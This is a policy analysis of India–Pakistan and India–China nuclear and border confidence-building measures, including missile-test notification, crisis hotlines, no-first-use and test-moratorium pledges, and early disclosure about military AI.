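Experts were supposed to work out the details of the Lahore memorandum by the middle of 1999. By then Indian and Pakistani forces were fighting near Kargil, where Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control while diplomats were preparing the memorandum. The Diplomat (2022) judged the memorandum only partly fulfilled, with notice of missile tests as its clear success. Even that notice was inconsistent at first. In March 2003, according to Dawn, Pakistan complained that India had tested a Prithvi missile without notice, a day after Pakistan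 had announced a test of its own. India had given notice of a longer-range Agni test that January.

The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* made the practice more exact. The signed text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires a state to give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. The state may not launch within 40 kilometres of the border or the Line of Control, or aim for a point within 75 kilometres of them. The confidential notice form has blanks for the dates but not for the missile type or launch site. It only confirms that the launch site, impact area and flight path comply with the rules. The recipient therefore learns very little beyond what it needs to avoid mistaking the test for an attack, although public warnings to aircraft and ships show roughly where the missile will fly.

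The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way and can manoeuvre. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles should be covered, since the text includes any "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile". India followed that reading in February 2008, when it gave notice before firing a missile from a submerged platform. *India Test-Launches Submarine Missile* (Boese) reports Pakistan's confirmation that India had "duly informed" it. But *Pakistan concerned at nuclearisation of Indian Ocean* (Yousaf, 2016) reports that India gave no notice in March 2016 before testing the K-4, a submarine missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres. India might argue that a missile fired from under water is not surface-to-surface, but its own notice in 2008 weakens that argument. Pakistan's spokesman argued in the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, that notice matters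 because another country can mistake a test for an attack wherever the missile is launched.

It is also unclear whether India and Pakistan comply with the 2005 agreement when they test short-range missiles. The Stimson Center memo reports that neither side gives notice of tactical ballistic missile tests, but it also mentions conflicting accounts. The agreement sets no minimum range, so failing to give notice of these tests would be a breach.

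The last of the four agreements, signed in February 2007, requires each side to report immediately any accident relating to nuclear weapons that could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. Officials are to use the hotlines between the foreign secretaries and between the DGMOs. Neither country has reported such an accident, so nobody knows how well this would work. The agreement may no longer be in force. It lasts five years at a time, and both sides must agree to each extension, under the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* (India's Ministry of External Affairs). They extended it in 2012 and again for 2017 to 2022, according to *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017). Neither government appears to have announced an extension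 since.

None of the four agreements provides for verification, and the Stimson Center memo describes it as ironic that two states so distrustful of each other take each other's word. The lack of verification matters less for missile tests, because a launch on land is hard to hide, but India conducted its K-4 test in secret and confirmed it only the following month.

The 2005 text requires the two governments to consult every year on how it is working and on possible amendments, so the memo's further finding that none of the agreements has a review mechanism is not quite right. These consultations had lapsed by 2011, when Dawn's *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts* (2011) described that December's nuclear talks as the first in four years. The last talks were in 2012. The governments still carry out the agreement's routine administrative tasks but no longer hold the consultations,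 where they would have discussed cruise missiles and submarines.

### Balakot, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Indian jets bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan, on 26 February, and India said it had hit a militant training camp. Pakistani aircraft retaliated the next morning, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot. During the same air battle, an Indian missile crew mistook an Indian helicopter for an intruder and shot it down near Srinagar, killing the six men aboard and a civilian on the ground.

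According to press reports soon afterwards, India threatened that night to fire missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan threatened to fire more in return. The messages went partly through diplomats and partly over a secure line between Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, and the head of Pakistan's military intelligence service. Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner to Pakistan, who had been recalled to New Delhi, later wrote that his Pakistani counterpart rang him around midnight to say that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to speak to Narendra Modi. Bisaria checked and replied that Modi was not available.

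Khan announced the next day that Pakistan would release the pilot, and the crisis ended. The foreign secretaries did not use their hotline, which India and Pakistan had agreed to create for such emergencies. The Stimson Center memo finds no sign that they have used it in any crisis. Bisaria's story suggests one reason. A leader who takes a call during a confrontation has to respond to what he hears, and one who thinks he is winning may prefer to let the other side wait.

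American officials spoke to both sides. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, claimed in his 2023 memoir that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for a strike. He also claimed that American diplomats spent hours convincing each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Neither government has confirmed this, and the story reflects well on Pompeo. If he is right, the two governments got their reassurance about nuclear weapons from Washington rather than from each other.

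India also did things that Pakistan could have misread and that no agreement covers. Indian and Pakistani experts at the SIPRI workshops told Saalman and Topychkanov that the Mirage 2000 jets India used can carry nuclear weapons, and that India sent two nuclear-powered submarines to sea during the crisis. One of them, the Arihant, can launch nuclear missiles. The agreements require notice of a test but not of a submarine patrol during a crisis.

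The 2005 agreement may have indirectly encouraged restraint in missile testing. During the 2001–02 standoff, Pakistan tested three kinds of missile in quick succession as a signal. The Stimson Center memo notes that neither India nor Pakistan did anything similar after the 2008 Mumbai attacks or after Balakot, but it does not credit the agreement with the change.

### The stray BrahMos, March 2022

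On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile from a base at Sirsa. Pakistani radar crews watched it turn and cross the border. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan, after roughly seven minutes in the air. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

India said nothing to Pakistan that night or the next day through the DGMOs, the foreign secretaries or its mission in Islamabad. On 10 March Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight at a press conference. On 11 March India's defence ministry admitted the launch and attributed it to a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, but India conducted its own inquiry instead. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, which showed that its first explanation had been incomplete.

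After the accident, Indian newspapers such as the Deccan Herald explained the 2005 notification agreement, but the agreement did not apply because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. The Stimson Center memo argues that Pakistan could have been better prepared if the two countries had already been giving notice of cruise missile tests. Such notice would help if a test missile went off course, but by India's account this was a maintenance accident, which could not have been announced three days ahead.

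The accident also showed how the two governments had narrowed their duty to notify each other when they turned the Lahore memorandum into a detailed agreement. In 1999 each promised to tell the other immediately of any "accidential, unauthorised or unexplained incident" (the misspelling is in the text) that could create a risk of nuclear war. An unexplained missile flying into Pakistan arguably fits that description. The 2007 agreement covered only accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and the launch of an unarmed BrahMos does not obviously qualify. That agreement had also expired about two weeks before the accident, unless the governments had renewed it.

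India's accidental missile launch caused no crisis, mainly because Pakistan's commanders waited. They had little to go on beyond the missile's behaviour and the fact that it came at a quiet time. They could hardly have treated a stray missile the same way in May 2025, when both countries were firing missiles. India could have telephoned Pakistan throughout the incident, but no officer had a clear duty to call, and admitting the mistake quickly would have embarrassed the air force. A rule requiring India's Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) to report stray weapons of any kind within minutes would have closed this gap.

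### Four days in May 2025

The DGMO hotline had its greatest success four years before the 2025 conflict. The two armies' 2003 ceasefire along the Line of Control had broken down, and India counted more than 5,000 violations in 2020. On 25 February 2021 the two DGMOs announced that they would observe the ceasefire again, and the firing almost stopped. The announcement followed months of secret contacts between the two governments, so the officers were carrying out a political decision, but the hotline gave them a way to settle the disputes over single shots that usually weaken a ceasefire.

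After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam on 22 April 2025, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, expelled Pakistan's military advisers and cut the permitted staff of each high commission from 55 to 30. Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, including the 1972 Simla Agreement, which established the Line of Control. Soldiers began firing across the Line every night. The firing continued after the two countries' directors general of military operations discussed it on their hotline on 29 April.

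Pakistan also ended the restraint over missile tests. It launched an Abdali ballistic missile on 3 May and a shorter-range Fatah missile on 5 May, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pakistan Tests Missile, India Orders Drills amid Kashmir Standoff* and Arab News' *Pakistan test fires surface-to-surface missile amid threat of war with India* (2025). Because notices under the 2005 agreement are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Pakistan sent one. If it did, India would have known that the launches were not an attack, but they were still plainly a warning.

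India struck nine sites early on 7 May. According to India's defence minister, the Indian DGMO, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, contacted the Pakistani side within about half an hour to explain that India had hit militant camps and not military targets. Ghai later said that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down and told him to expect a severe response. Pakistan's military spokesman described the same contact as an Indian request for a ceasefire, and said Pakistan had answered that it would talk only after it had retaliated. India used the hotline as intended, to limit misunderstanding, but this did not prevent retaliation because Pakistan understood what had happened and intended to respond. India's message also came across as a plea to stop, and fear of giving that impression is one reason leaders avoid hotlines.

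The fighting grew to include drones, long-range missiles and strikes on air bases. On 10 May, after Indian missiles had hit several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan had launched a large counterattack, the Pakistani DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, spoke to Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. Indian time that day. Their governments still disagree about how the call came about.

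| | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to stop | Pakistan, after the strikes on its air bases | India, which had asked on 7 May |
| How the call came about | Pakistan's high commission asked for it at 12:37; the DGMOs spoke at 15:35 | Pakistan answered India's earlier request once it had retaliated and foreign governments had asked it to |
| Role of the United States | it spoke to both sides but did not mediate | it helped to bring about the ceasefire, for which the prime minister thanked President Trump |
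| What would follow | further talks between the DGMOs only | wider talks, including on Kashmir |

Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and said that the United States had mediated it during a long night of talks. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that India and Pakistan would begin talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India denied agreeing to this. Pakistan later nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. Modi told Trump by telephone in June that India had never accepted mediation and never would.

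The two accounts differ less than they seem to. India acknowledges that Rubio and Vice President JD Vance spoke to its leaders during the fighting, and Pakistan does not dispute that the DGMOs settled the terms. American officials probably helped each side learn that the other was ready to stop, and the DGMOs then made the agreement. Whether this is called mediation matters a great deal to India, which has a policy against outside involvement, and to Pakistan, which has sought it.

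India's account of the events raises doubts about the hotline. Its foreign ministry said that Pakistan had technical difficulty getting through, so the request for a call came from Pakistan's high commission, whose staff India had just cut. The call took place nearly three hours after that request because of General Ghai's availability. Firing continued for some hours after the deadline, then died down. The DGMOs spoke again on 12 May and discussed reducing troops near the border. The ceasefire has mostly held, though EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, lists press reports of brief exchanges of fire in September 2025 and in January and February 2026.

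The conflict was also the hardest test yet of the 1988 agreement. One of the air bases India hit, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another is near the Kirana Hills, where many analysts believe Pakistan has stored warheads, and rumours spread that India had bombed the hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. The agreement covers stores of radioactive material, but Pakistan is unlikely to have told India where its warheads are. India could therefore have hit a warhead store without hitting anything on the list Pakistan gives it.

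Pakistan accused India of shelling the Noseri dam, part of a hydroelectric project in Kashmir, and India denied it. The 1988 agreement does not cover dams, although some analysts have suggested adding them.

*Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026), a memo for the French Institute of International Relations, calls the debate about whether nuclear deterrence worked in the crisis "familiar but incomplete". Akhtar writes that Pakistan is now modernising its forces with drones, precision strikes, missile defence, cyberattacks and AI-enabled surveillance in mind. The India–Pakistan nuclear agreements do not mention any of these.

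### Galwan, June 2020

India and China wrote their rules to manage encounters between their border patrols. The two governments disagree about where the Line of Actual Control runs, so their soldiers patrol overlapping areas and regularly meet.

| Agreement | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 1993, peace and tranquillity | respect the Line; use no force; keep forces to a minimum level |
| 1996, military CBMs | no shooting or blasting within 2 kilometres of the Line; no combat aircraft within 10 kilometres; avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops nearby and give notice of those above 5,000 |
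| 2005, protocol | patrols that meet must stop, use no force and return to their bases |
| 2013, border defence cooperation | do not follow the other side's patrols; ask for an explanation when in doubt |

The 1996 agreement stated that full implementation depended on China and India reaching a common understanding of the Line of Actual Control. The two sides promised to exchange maps but did so only for the middle sector. They also never set the numerical ceilings on troops, tanks and guns that the agreement envisaged, so "a minimum level" stayed undefined.

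In the spring of 2020 China moved large numbers of troops up to the Line in Ladakh, and Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with fists and stones at two places in May. The 2013 agreement's rule about asking for an explanation did little good. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said later in 2020 that China had given five different explanations for the deployment. Corps commanders met on 6 June and agreed to withdraw. On the night of 15 June, while troops were supposed to be pulling back in the Galwan valley, the two sides fought for hours with stones, iron rods and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China acknowledged four deaths of its own in February 2021.

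Nobody fired a shot when Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley in June 2020. When critics asked why the Indian soldiers had not used their guns, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that it was long-standing practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements not to use firearms in face-offs. Troops kept to that rule during the worst violence on the border in 45 years, which very likely kept deaths down. But they broke nearly everything else in the agreements, including the ban on force and the duty to return to base.

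The channels worked quickly once the fighting was over. Major generals met at the site within a day, the foreign ministers spoke on 17 June, and China returned ten captured Indian soldiers on 18 June. Doval and Wang Yi spoke on 5 July, and troops began to leave the Galwan valley the next day. These contacts did not end the wider standoff. Each side kept tens of thousands of troops near the Line, and commanders needed more than 20 rounds of talks before the last disengagement in October 2024.

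The firearms rule then weakened. India reportedly allowed its commanders to use guns in extraordinary circumstances, and on 7 September soldiers fired warning shots near Pangong Lake, the first shots on the Line since 1975. Each side accused the other of firing them. Three days later the two foreign ministers promised in Moscow to abide by all existing agreements and to work on new CBMs as the situation eased. The hotlines and generals' meetings of 2026 are the first substantial result of that promise.

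The rule against shooting applies to any weapon, so it would cover an armed robot on the Line as much as a soldier, and the other side would notice a breach at once. The rules on face-offs would be harder to apply to robots, since they depend on two patrols recognising each other and deciding to turn back.

### Why some measures lasted

India and Pakistan have kept up the measures with a fixed date or format. Their diplomats exchange the lists and send most of the missile notices even when relations are bad. A crisis call, however, depends on one side choosing to make it and the other choosing to answer. The two sides reached agreements over the DGMO line in 2021 and on 10 May 2025, when both governments had already decided to stop fighting. The line achieved nothing on 29 April or 7 May 2025, when at least one government had not.

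The subject matter of the agreements also affected how well they held up. The lists and notices do not mention Kashmir, and neither army wants to hit a reactor or be surprised by a missile test. The Chinese and Indian rules on patrols and troop levels, however, applied to the disputed land itself. If one side thinks the Line is a kilometre further forward than the other side does, its soldiers can break the agreement while believing they are keeping it.

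Both pairs of states also broke rules that stood in the way of something they badly wanted to do. China broke its promise to keep forces to a minimum because it wanted to change the position in Ladakh, and India wanted to test the K-4 in secret. By contrast, obeying the 1988 agreement has meant giving up very little, since an attack on a reactor would bring fallout, international outrage and probably retaliation in kind. Routine compliance is therefore weak evidence that either side would accept a limit that meant giving up something it valued.

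The habit of restraint may have mattered as much as any written agreement. Repussard and colleagues describe a November 2024 dialogue in Manama where experts discussed whether new technologies might undermine the "culture of restraint" that had helped India and Pakistan through earlier crises. An earlier study from the same institute had found that each side relied on the other to hold back, and had warned that this confidence could become complacency. In May 2025, the month after the report on the dialogue came out, India struck deeper into Pakistan than at any time since the 1971 war, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones on a larger scale than ever before.

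### CBM fatigue

A 2021 report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies claimed that the long and troubled history of confidence-building measures (CBMs) in South Asia had produced "CBM fatigue". Saalman and Topychkanov heard similar complaints. A Pakistani expert listed "missed opportunities and violations" under the Lahore Declaration and other agreements, and said that stalled efforts had left people sceptical. An Indian military expert thought both countries avoided formal statements because of the "public glare" and recriminations they bring at home.

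India and Pakistan have signed no nuclear agreement since 2007, and their nuclear talks have lapsed. The Stimson Center memo warns that complacency about existing agreements could lead one side to abandon them. That would be easy under the 2005 agreement, which either government can leave with six months' notice.

India and Pakistan exchanged lists in January 2026 even though they had no high commissioners in place, the Indus Waters Treaty was in abeyance and the air strikes were still recent. Governments tired of their existing agreements would have used these circumstances as an excuse to stop, so "fatigue" does not describe how the two treat those agreements. The word fits India and China even less well, since they added hotlines and generals' meetings after the old rules had failed.

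The exchange is useful as a signal that nothing has changed, provided that both sides keep it up in bad years as well as good ones. Sceptics think it survives because it means nothing. Toby Dalton, an American analyst quoted in the Stimson Center memo, wrote that its banality suggests it has "little practical contemporary meaning" for peace in the region. India does learn almost nothing new about Pakistan from a list it has already seen 34 times. But if Pakistan failed to deliver a list one January, it would alarm India, which would probably ask why.

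Akhtar and Neog think the agreement has lasted because its aims are modest, and warn that widening it could make it too cumbersome to use or too broad to enforce. Seven months after their paper appeared, both took part in the Istanbul dialogue and helped write the proposal to extend the agreement to cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The two positions are compatible if the new promise goes into a separate document. Cyberattacks are hard to detect and harder to trace, so accusations of cheating would be likely, but a separate document could keep them from interrupting the exchange of lists.

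## How one-sided pledges have been received

The lists and launch notices bind India and Pakistan equally. Governments in the region have also made one-sided nuclear pledges, which are the closest precedents for one state becoming more transparent about military AI on its own. China made its no-first-use pledge in 1964. India wrote a similar one into a draft doctrine in 1999 and adopted it, with exceptions, in 2003. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1998.

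### China's pledge, as India read it

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first on 16 October 1964, the day it exploded its first nuclear device. It had defeated India in a border war two years earlier, and the pledge reassured few people in New Delhi. By December, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri was asking the other nuclear powers to protect countries without nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats sought a guarantee for several years but never got one they could rely on. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. After the 1998 tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee began his explanation to President Clinton by citing a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962.

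China gave up very little in 1964 by promising not to use nuclear weapons first, because a country with one bomb and no missile to carry it could gain nothing by striking first. The promise later constrained China more, since it ruled out nuclear threats over Taiwan. It still constrains China little against India, because China's conventional forces are stronger.

India cannot verify China's no-first-use pledge and has to rely on indirect signs. For decades the best sign was China's practice of storing warheads apart from missiles, which now seems to be weakening. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), by a former Indian diplomat, describes a Chinese shift to missiles that can launch quickly and to an "early-warning counterstrike" strategy, under which China would fire once its sensors detected incoming missiles, before any had landed. China could fairly call that retaliation,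 but if the sensors were wrong, it would have struck first by mistake. Sood notes that China has announced no change to its pledge, and advises India to watch the build-up. Some Indian analysts also ask whether the pledge covers territory that China regards as its own, such as Arunachal Pradesh.

India has responded to China's no-first-use pledge with longer-range weapons. In March 2024 it tested the Agni-V missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target (MIRV). But India also behaves as though it does not expect a Chinese nuclear attack over the border. Pakistan keeps the option of first use because its conventional forces are weaker than India's. India's conventional forces are weaker than China's, but it has built up its troops in Ladakh rather than keep the option of first use against China.

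Sood observes that neither China nor India has made nuclear threats since their 2020 standoff began. He can't tell whether this is because both have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, or because China thinks it beneath a great power to threaten a weaker rival. Since the two governments do not discuss their nuclear forces, nobody outside Beijing can easily settle the question.

### India's pledge, as Pakistan and China read it

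An advisory board to the Indian government published the 1999 draft of India's nuclear doctrine, and a cabinet committee issued the official summary in January 2003. The draft promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states unless they were allied to a nuclear power. The 2003 text dropped that condition but kept the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. All three countries have joined the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, so the exception should never apply. A suspicious Pakistani planner could still worry that India would use it as a pretext, for instance after a chemical attack by militants.

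India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first means giving up the chance to destroy some Pakistani weapons before Pakistan can fire them. It also requires India to build forces that could survive an attack, so the 1999 draft nuclear doctrine called for aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and weapons at sea. Pakistani officials now cite these forces as evidence against the pledge.

In May 1998 India offered to discuss a no-first-use agreement, but Pakistan was not interested. Noor (2023), in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine*, traces Pakistan's nuclear programme to its defeat in 1971, India's 1974 test and a widening gap in conventional strength. India's no-first-use pledge does not address that gap. Believing the pledge would still be useful, because a government that did not fear a surprise nuclear strike would have less reason to keep its own weapons ready.

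Indian politicians have made India's no-first-use pledge harder to believe. Dawn's commentator recalls that the Bharatiya Janata Party promised in its 2014 manifesto to revise the nuclear doctrine. After the party won power, one defence minister publicly asked in 2016 why India should bind itself, while calling this a personal view, and another cast doubt on the pledge in 2019. Neither statement changed the official policy.

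Pakistan's one apparent pledge was even shorter-lived. In November 2008, when an interviewer asked whether Pakistan would adopt no first use, President Asif Ali Zardari replied that he was against nuclear warfare altogether. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) records that people took this as a yes and the military pushed back. Gunmen attacked Mumbai a few days later. The episode gave India good reason to ask whether a civilian leader in Islamabad can commit the army.

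China has given India's pledge little public credit and left India out of the no-first-use treaty it proposes to others. But at the SIPRI workshops, one Chinese nuclear expert suggested to Saalman and Topychkanov that China and India could agree on restraint, including no first use. There is no sign that India's pledge has affected the size of China's arsenal.

### Twelve warheads at sea

The most recent challenge to India's pledge came on 8 June 2026, when SIPRI estimated that India may have put 12 warheads on one submarine. India's World (2026), an Indian magazine, points out that the claim rests on a single, carefully worded sentence, and that SIPRI still counts 178 Indian warheads in storage. Kristensen and Korda inferred the deployment from India's moves towards submarine patrols and towards storing missiles in sealed canisters, which can keep them ready to fire. They do not claim that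 anyone has seen the warheads.

Pakistan's Foreign Office said three days later that the reports had not surprised it (ARY News, *Pakistan not surprised by India nuclear warhead deployment*, 2026). Akram (2026), a former Pakistani ambassador, agreed in the column *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia*, but called the deployment a dangerous escalation. Pakistan had reason to expect the deployment. In November 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the submarine Arihant had completed a deterrence patrol and called this an answer to "nuclear blackmail", a phrase Indian leaders normally use about Pakistan.

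The tone sharpened in October 2026, when Mazhar Jamil, the adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, dismissed the Indian pledge as a "diplomatic ruse" in a London speech. He also said that India's capability for continuous patrols "points toward India adopting an offensive first-strike posture", as Arab News reported, but Kristensen and Korda describe the patrols as occasional. Jamil had given a different account that May. According to a press release from CISS (2026), an Islamabad think tank, he told a seminar that India's long-range missiles were not aimed only at Pakistan or China, and could threaten Western capitals.

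Khalid Kidwai, another adviser to the Authority, told a conference in Islamabad on 20–21 October that Pakistan might review how it deploys its own weapons. Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026) reports that a colleague, Sarfraz Sattar, also listed missile canisters, MIRVs and missile defences as signs of an Indian shift towards first use. Some of these deserve more concern than the submarine. Several accurate warheads on one missile would help India attack many Pakistani launchers at once, and missile defences could intercept missiles fired from the few that survived. Canisters are more ambiguous because they shorten the time to launch for both a first strike and retaliation.

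The submarine itself is a poor first-strike weapon. Twelve warheads could not destroy a force of about 170 spread over air bases and mobile launchers. The range of its missiles is also a severe limit. Arihant can carry 12 K-15 missiles, three in each of its four tubes, so it is probably the submarine SIPRI has in mind. Sood gives the K-15 a range of 750 kilometres and its successor, the K-4, 3,500. Measured on a map, those ranges give roughly the following reach:

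| Missile | From the head of the Bay of Bengal | From the Arabian Sea, off Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| K-15 | no city in Pakistan and no large one in China | Karachi, but not Lahore or Islamabad |
| K-4 | all of Pakistan; Beijing, but only just | all of Pakistan; parts of western China |

Pakistani officials are therefore right to doubt that the warheads now at sea can deter China. Dawn's commentator also doubted this, because relations between India and China have improved since 2024. The K-4 missile would enable India to deter China from the sea, but Kristensen and Korda think it needs more tests.

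India says its no-first-use pledge still stands. On 9 October its delegate told the UN that its capabilities were defensive and that worries about escalation were "best judged by conduct over time" (ABP Live's *India Tells UN Nuclear Weapons Are Not 'Routine Instruments Of Statecraft'*). Ten days later the parliamentarian Manish Tewari, speaking for India, repeated an older offer to turn the pledge into a multilateral legal commitment (IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal*, 2026). A treaty would make the pledge harder to revoke, but it would not help other states see whether India meant to keep it.

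In The Tribune's *Pakistan steps up strategic rhetoric*, a former chairman of the board that drafted the 1999 doctrine replied more directly that Kidwai was treating a second-strike force as preparation for a first strike. He also quoted Kidwai's claim that there is "no place for India's strategic weapons to hide". If Indian planners believe that, they have a strong reason to send more warheads to sea. Kidwai said that Pakistan would need sea-based weapons of its own in response. The former chairman still recommended talks and confidence-building measures, even if they are of limited use at first.

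### From Washington to Islamabad

Pakistan's reaction is the last step in a sequence that begins with the United States. A Russian expert described it to Saalman and Topychkanov as a "cascade security dilemma", in which China arms to make up for American advantages, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. Sood calls the relationship among the four countries a "nuclear chain", and Rabia Akhtar calls it a "nuclear tetraplex" in the announcement for *Nuclear Tetraplex*, a seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center.

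American missile defences give China a reason to put several warheads on one missile (known as MIRVs), because some would be more likely to get through. China began doing so in 2014. India tested a MIRV missile in 2024, and Pakistan has been testing one, called Ababeel, since 2017. The dates overlap, so each programme cannot simply be a copy of the one before. Pakistan presented Ababeel as an answer to Indian missile defences, but Sood thinks the links between the programmes are loose. A government may also find it convenient to blame a stronger rival for a weapon it wanted anyway.

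The links among the three countries still make it hard for India to reassure Pakistan. If India kept its armed submarines in the Bay of Bengal and announced this, Pakistan would be out of range of their K-15 missiles. Once the K-4 enters service, the promise would no longer reassure Pakistan, because the missile could hit all of Pakistan from anywhere in the bay where it could reach Beijing. Announcing a patrol area would also help the Chinese navy find the submarines. If India instead brought the warheads ashore, Pakistan would gain some reassurance, but India would have fewer weapons able to survive a Chinese attack.

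Some steps avoid this difficulty. Jamil complained that India gives no advance notice of submarine missile tests. India could start giving notice without revealing a submarine patrol or giving up a weapon.

### The promise not to test

India announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in May 1998, after exploding what it said were five devices. Pakistan tested at the end of that month and announced its own moratorium on 11 June. In the Lahore memorandum of 1999, both promised to continue their moratoriums unless extraordinary events put their supreme interests at risk. The two countries have not tested since 1998, though they have not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests.

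By promising not to test nuclear weapons again, India accepted a lasting disadvantage against China, its stronger neighbour, which had carried out 45 tests before it stopped in 1996. India says that one of its 1998 devices was a hydrogen bomb, but many foreign seismologists thought the explosion was too small. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said publicly that the device had failed to perform as designed and that India needed to test again. Indian officials rejected this.

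Breaking the promise would also hurt India. The moratorium helped India obtain its 2008 exemption from international limits on nuclear trade, and American law would generally require Washington to end nuclear cooperation if India tested. Jamil now wants the exemption reversed, which would give India one less reason to refrain from testing.

Other states can also check whether both countries are keeping the promise. The test-ban treaty's network of more than 300 stations monitors for explosions in every country, including those that have not signed the treaty. It could miss a very small explosion. Seismologists found no signal from two devices of less than a kiloton that India said it had exploded on 13 May 1998. But a successful hydrogen bomb test would be far larger and almost impossible to hide.

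The Bayes calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this affects a neighbour's confidence. Suppose a state that did not take its moratorium seriously had a one in ten chance of testing in any year. Its chance of going 28 years without a test would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5 per cent. A neighbour that was 30 per cent confident in the moratorium in 1998 should now be about 89 per cent confident. A state secretly willing to strike first, by contrast, would do so only in an extreme crisis, with a chance of perhaps one in a thousand each year. Twenty-eight years without a first strike would then raise the neighbour's confidence from 30 per cent to less than 31. By India's own standard of conduct over time, its test moratorium has earned considerable trust, but the absence of a first strike is only weak evidence that it would keep its no-first-use pledge.

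India and Pakistan have each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing. In November 2025 President Trump claimed that Pakistan was among the countries testing in secret. Pakistan answered that it would not be the first to resume testing. India's foreign ministry said that secret nuclear activity was in keeping with Pakistan's history, but India did not test, and it had little reason to without published seismic evidence of a Pakistani explosion. The moratoria remained separate promises because India had not taken up Pakistan's 2016 offer to turn them into a bilateral agreement.

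Even so, the moratoria did not build general trust between the two governments or slow the growth of their arsenals. In 1998 each country probably had a few dozen warheads at most. The Arms Control Association's *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review* (2024) put each arsenal at about 170 warheads in 2024, and India has added about 20 since. A test ban restricts new designs, but both countries could keep building the ones they already had.

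### Pledges about AI

Tewari also told the UN in October 2026 that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is much more like no first use than the test moratorium, because a neighbour would discover a breach only in a war, if at all. Pakistan will probably judge the statement by what it already thinks of India, much as it judged the submarine. It may also take any later report of AI in Indian command systems as proof that the statement was false, even if the software only schedules maintenance.

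A promise about something visible would have better prospects. If India unilaterally promised to keep armed autonomous machines out of a strip along the Line of Control, each month without a sighting would add some credibility to the promise. It would still lack the outside support that the test moratorium has had, because a government that breaks its word about military AI does not lose trade privileges or face penalties under foreign law.

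## Whether openness about military AI can be informative and safe

China, India and Pakistan already disclose a fair amount about their military AI through product launches, press briefings, procurement notices and parades. Most of it seems meant to impress voters, buyers or enemies. Governments tend to talk about speed and accuracy when they want to impress, and about who controls a system and what it will not do when they want to reassure a neighbour. Indian officials often do both in the same speech, so Pakistani readers have to decide which part to believe.

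### India's products and its testing framework

India formed an AI task force for defence in 2018. A year later it created a Defence AI Council, chaired by the defence minister, and a Defence AI Project Agency to support it. Part of the budget is public. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the agency receives $12 million a year, and *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya 2026) reports the same amount for each of the three armed services. If these are separate allocations, they total $48 million a year, compared with an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion for China. But the AI budget leaves out important systems such as Akashteer, the army's automated air defence network. The Akashteer contract was worth 1,982 crore rupees (about $240 million), according to The Hitavada's *BEL's Akashteer proves its mettle*.

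On 11 July 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi. Some were mundane, such as a monitor for tired drivers and software that looks for bad welds in X-rays, but Singh's website also lists "Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" among the categories. Zee Business' *Big push for Artificial Intelligence!* quotes him as saying that new autonomous weapons "can destroy enemy establishments without human control", though he may have meant the technology in general. India Strategic reported that he also said at the event that India "does not desire domination". The launch showed neighbours which fields interested India, but not which of the 75 products its forces would use.

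India's most reassuring disclosure came on 17 October 2024, when the Chief of Defence Staff and the head of DRDO launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. Its five principles, which Gowri (2025) describes as specific to defence, are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Riskier systems are supposed to get closer scrutiny. Neighbours can learn from the framework that India is supposed to test AI before soldiers rely on it, but they still do not know which systems have passed or whether any has failed.

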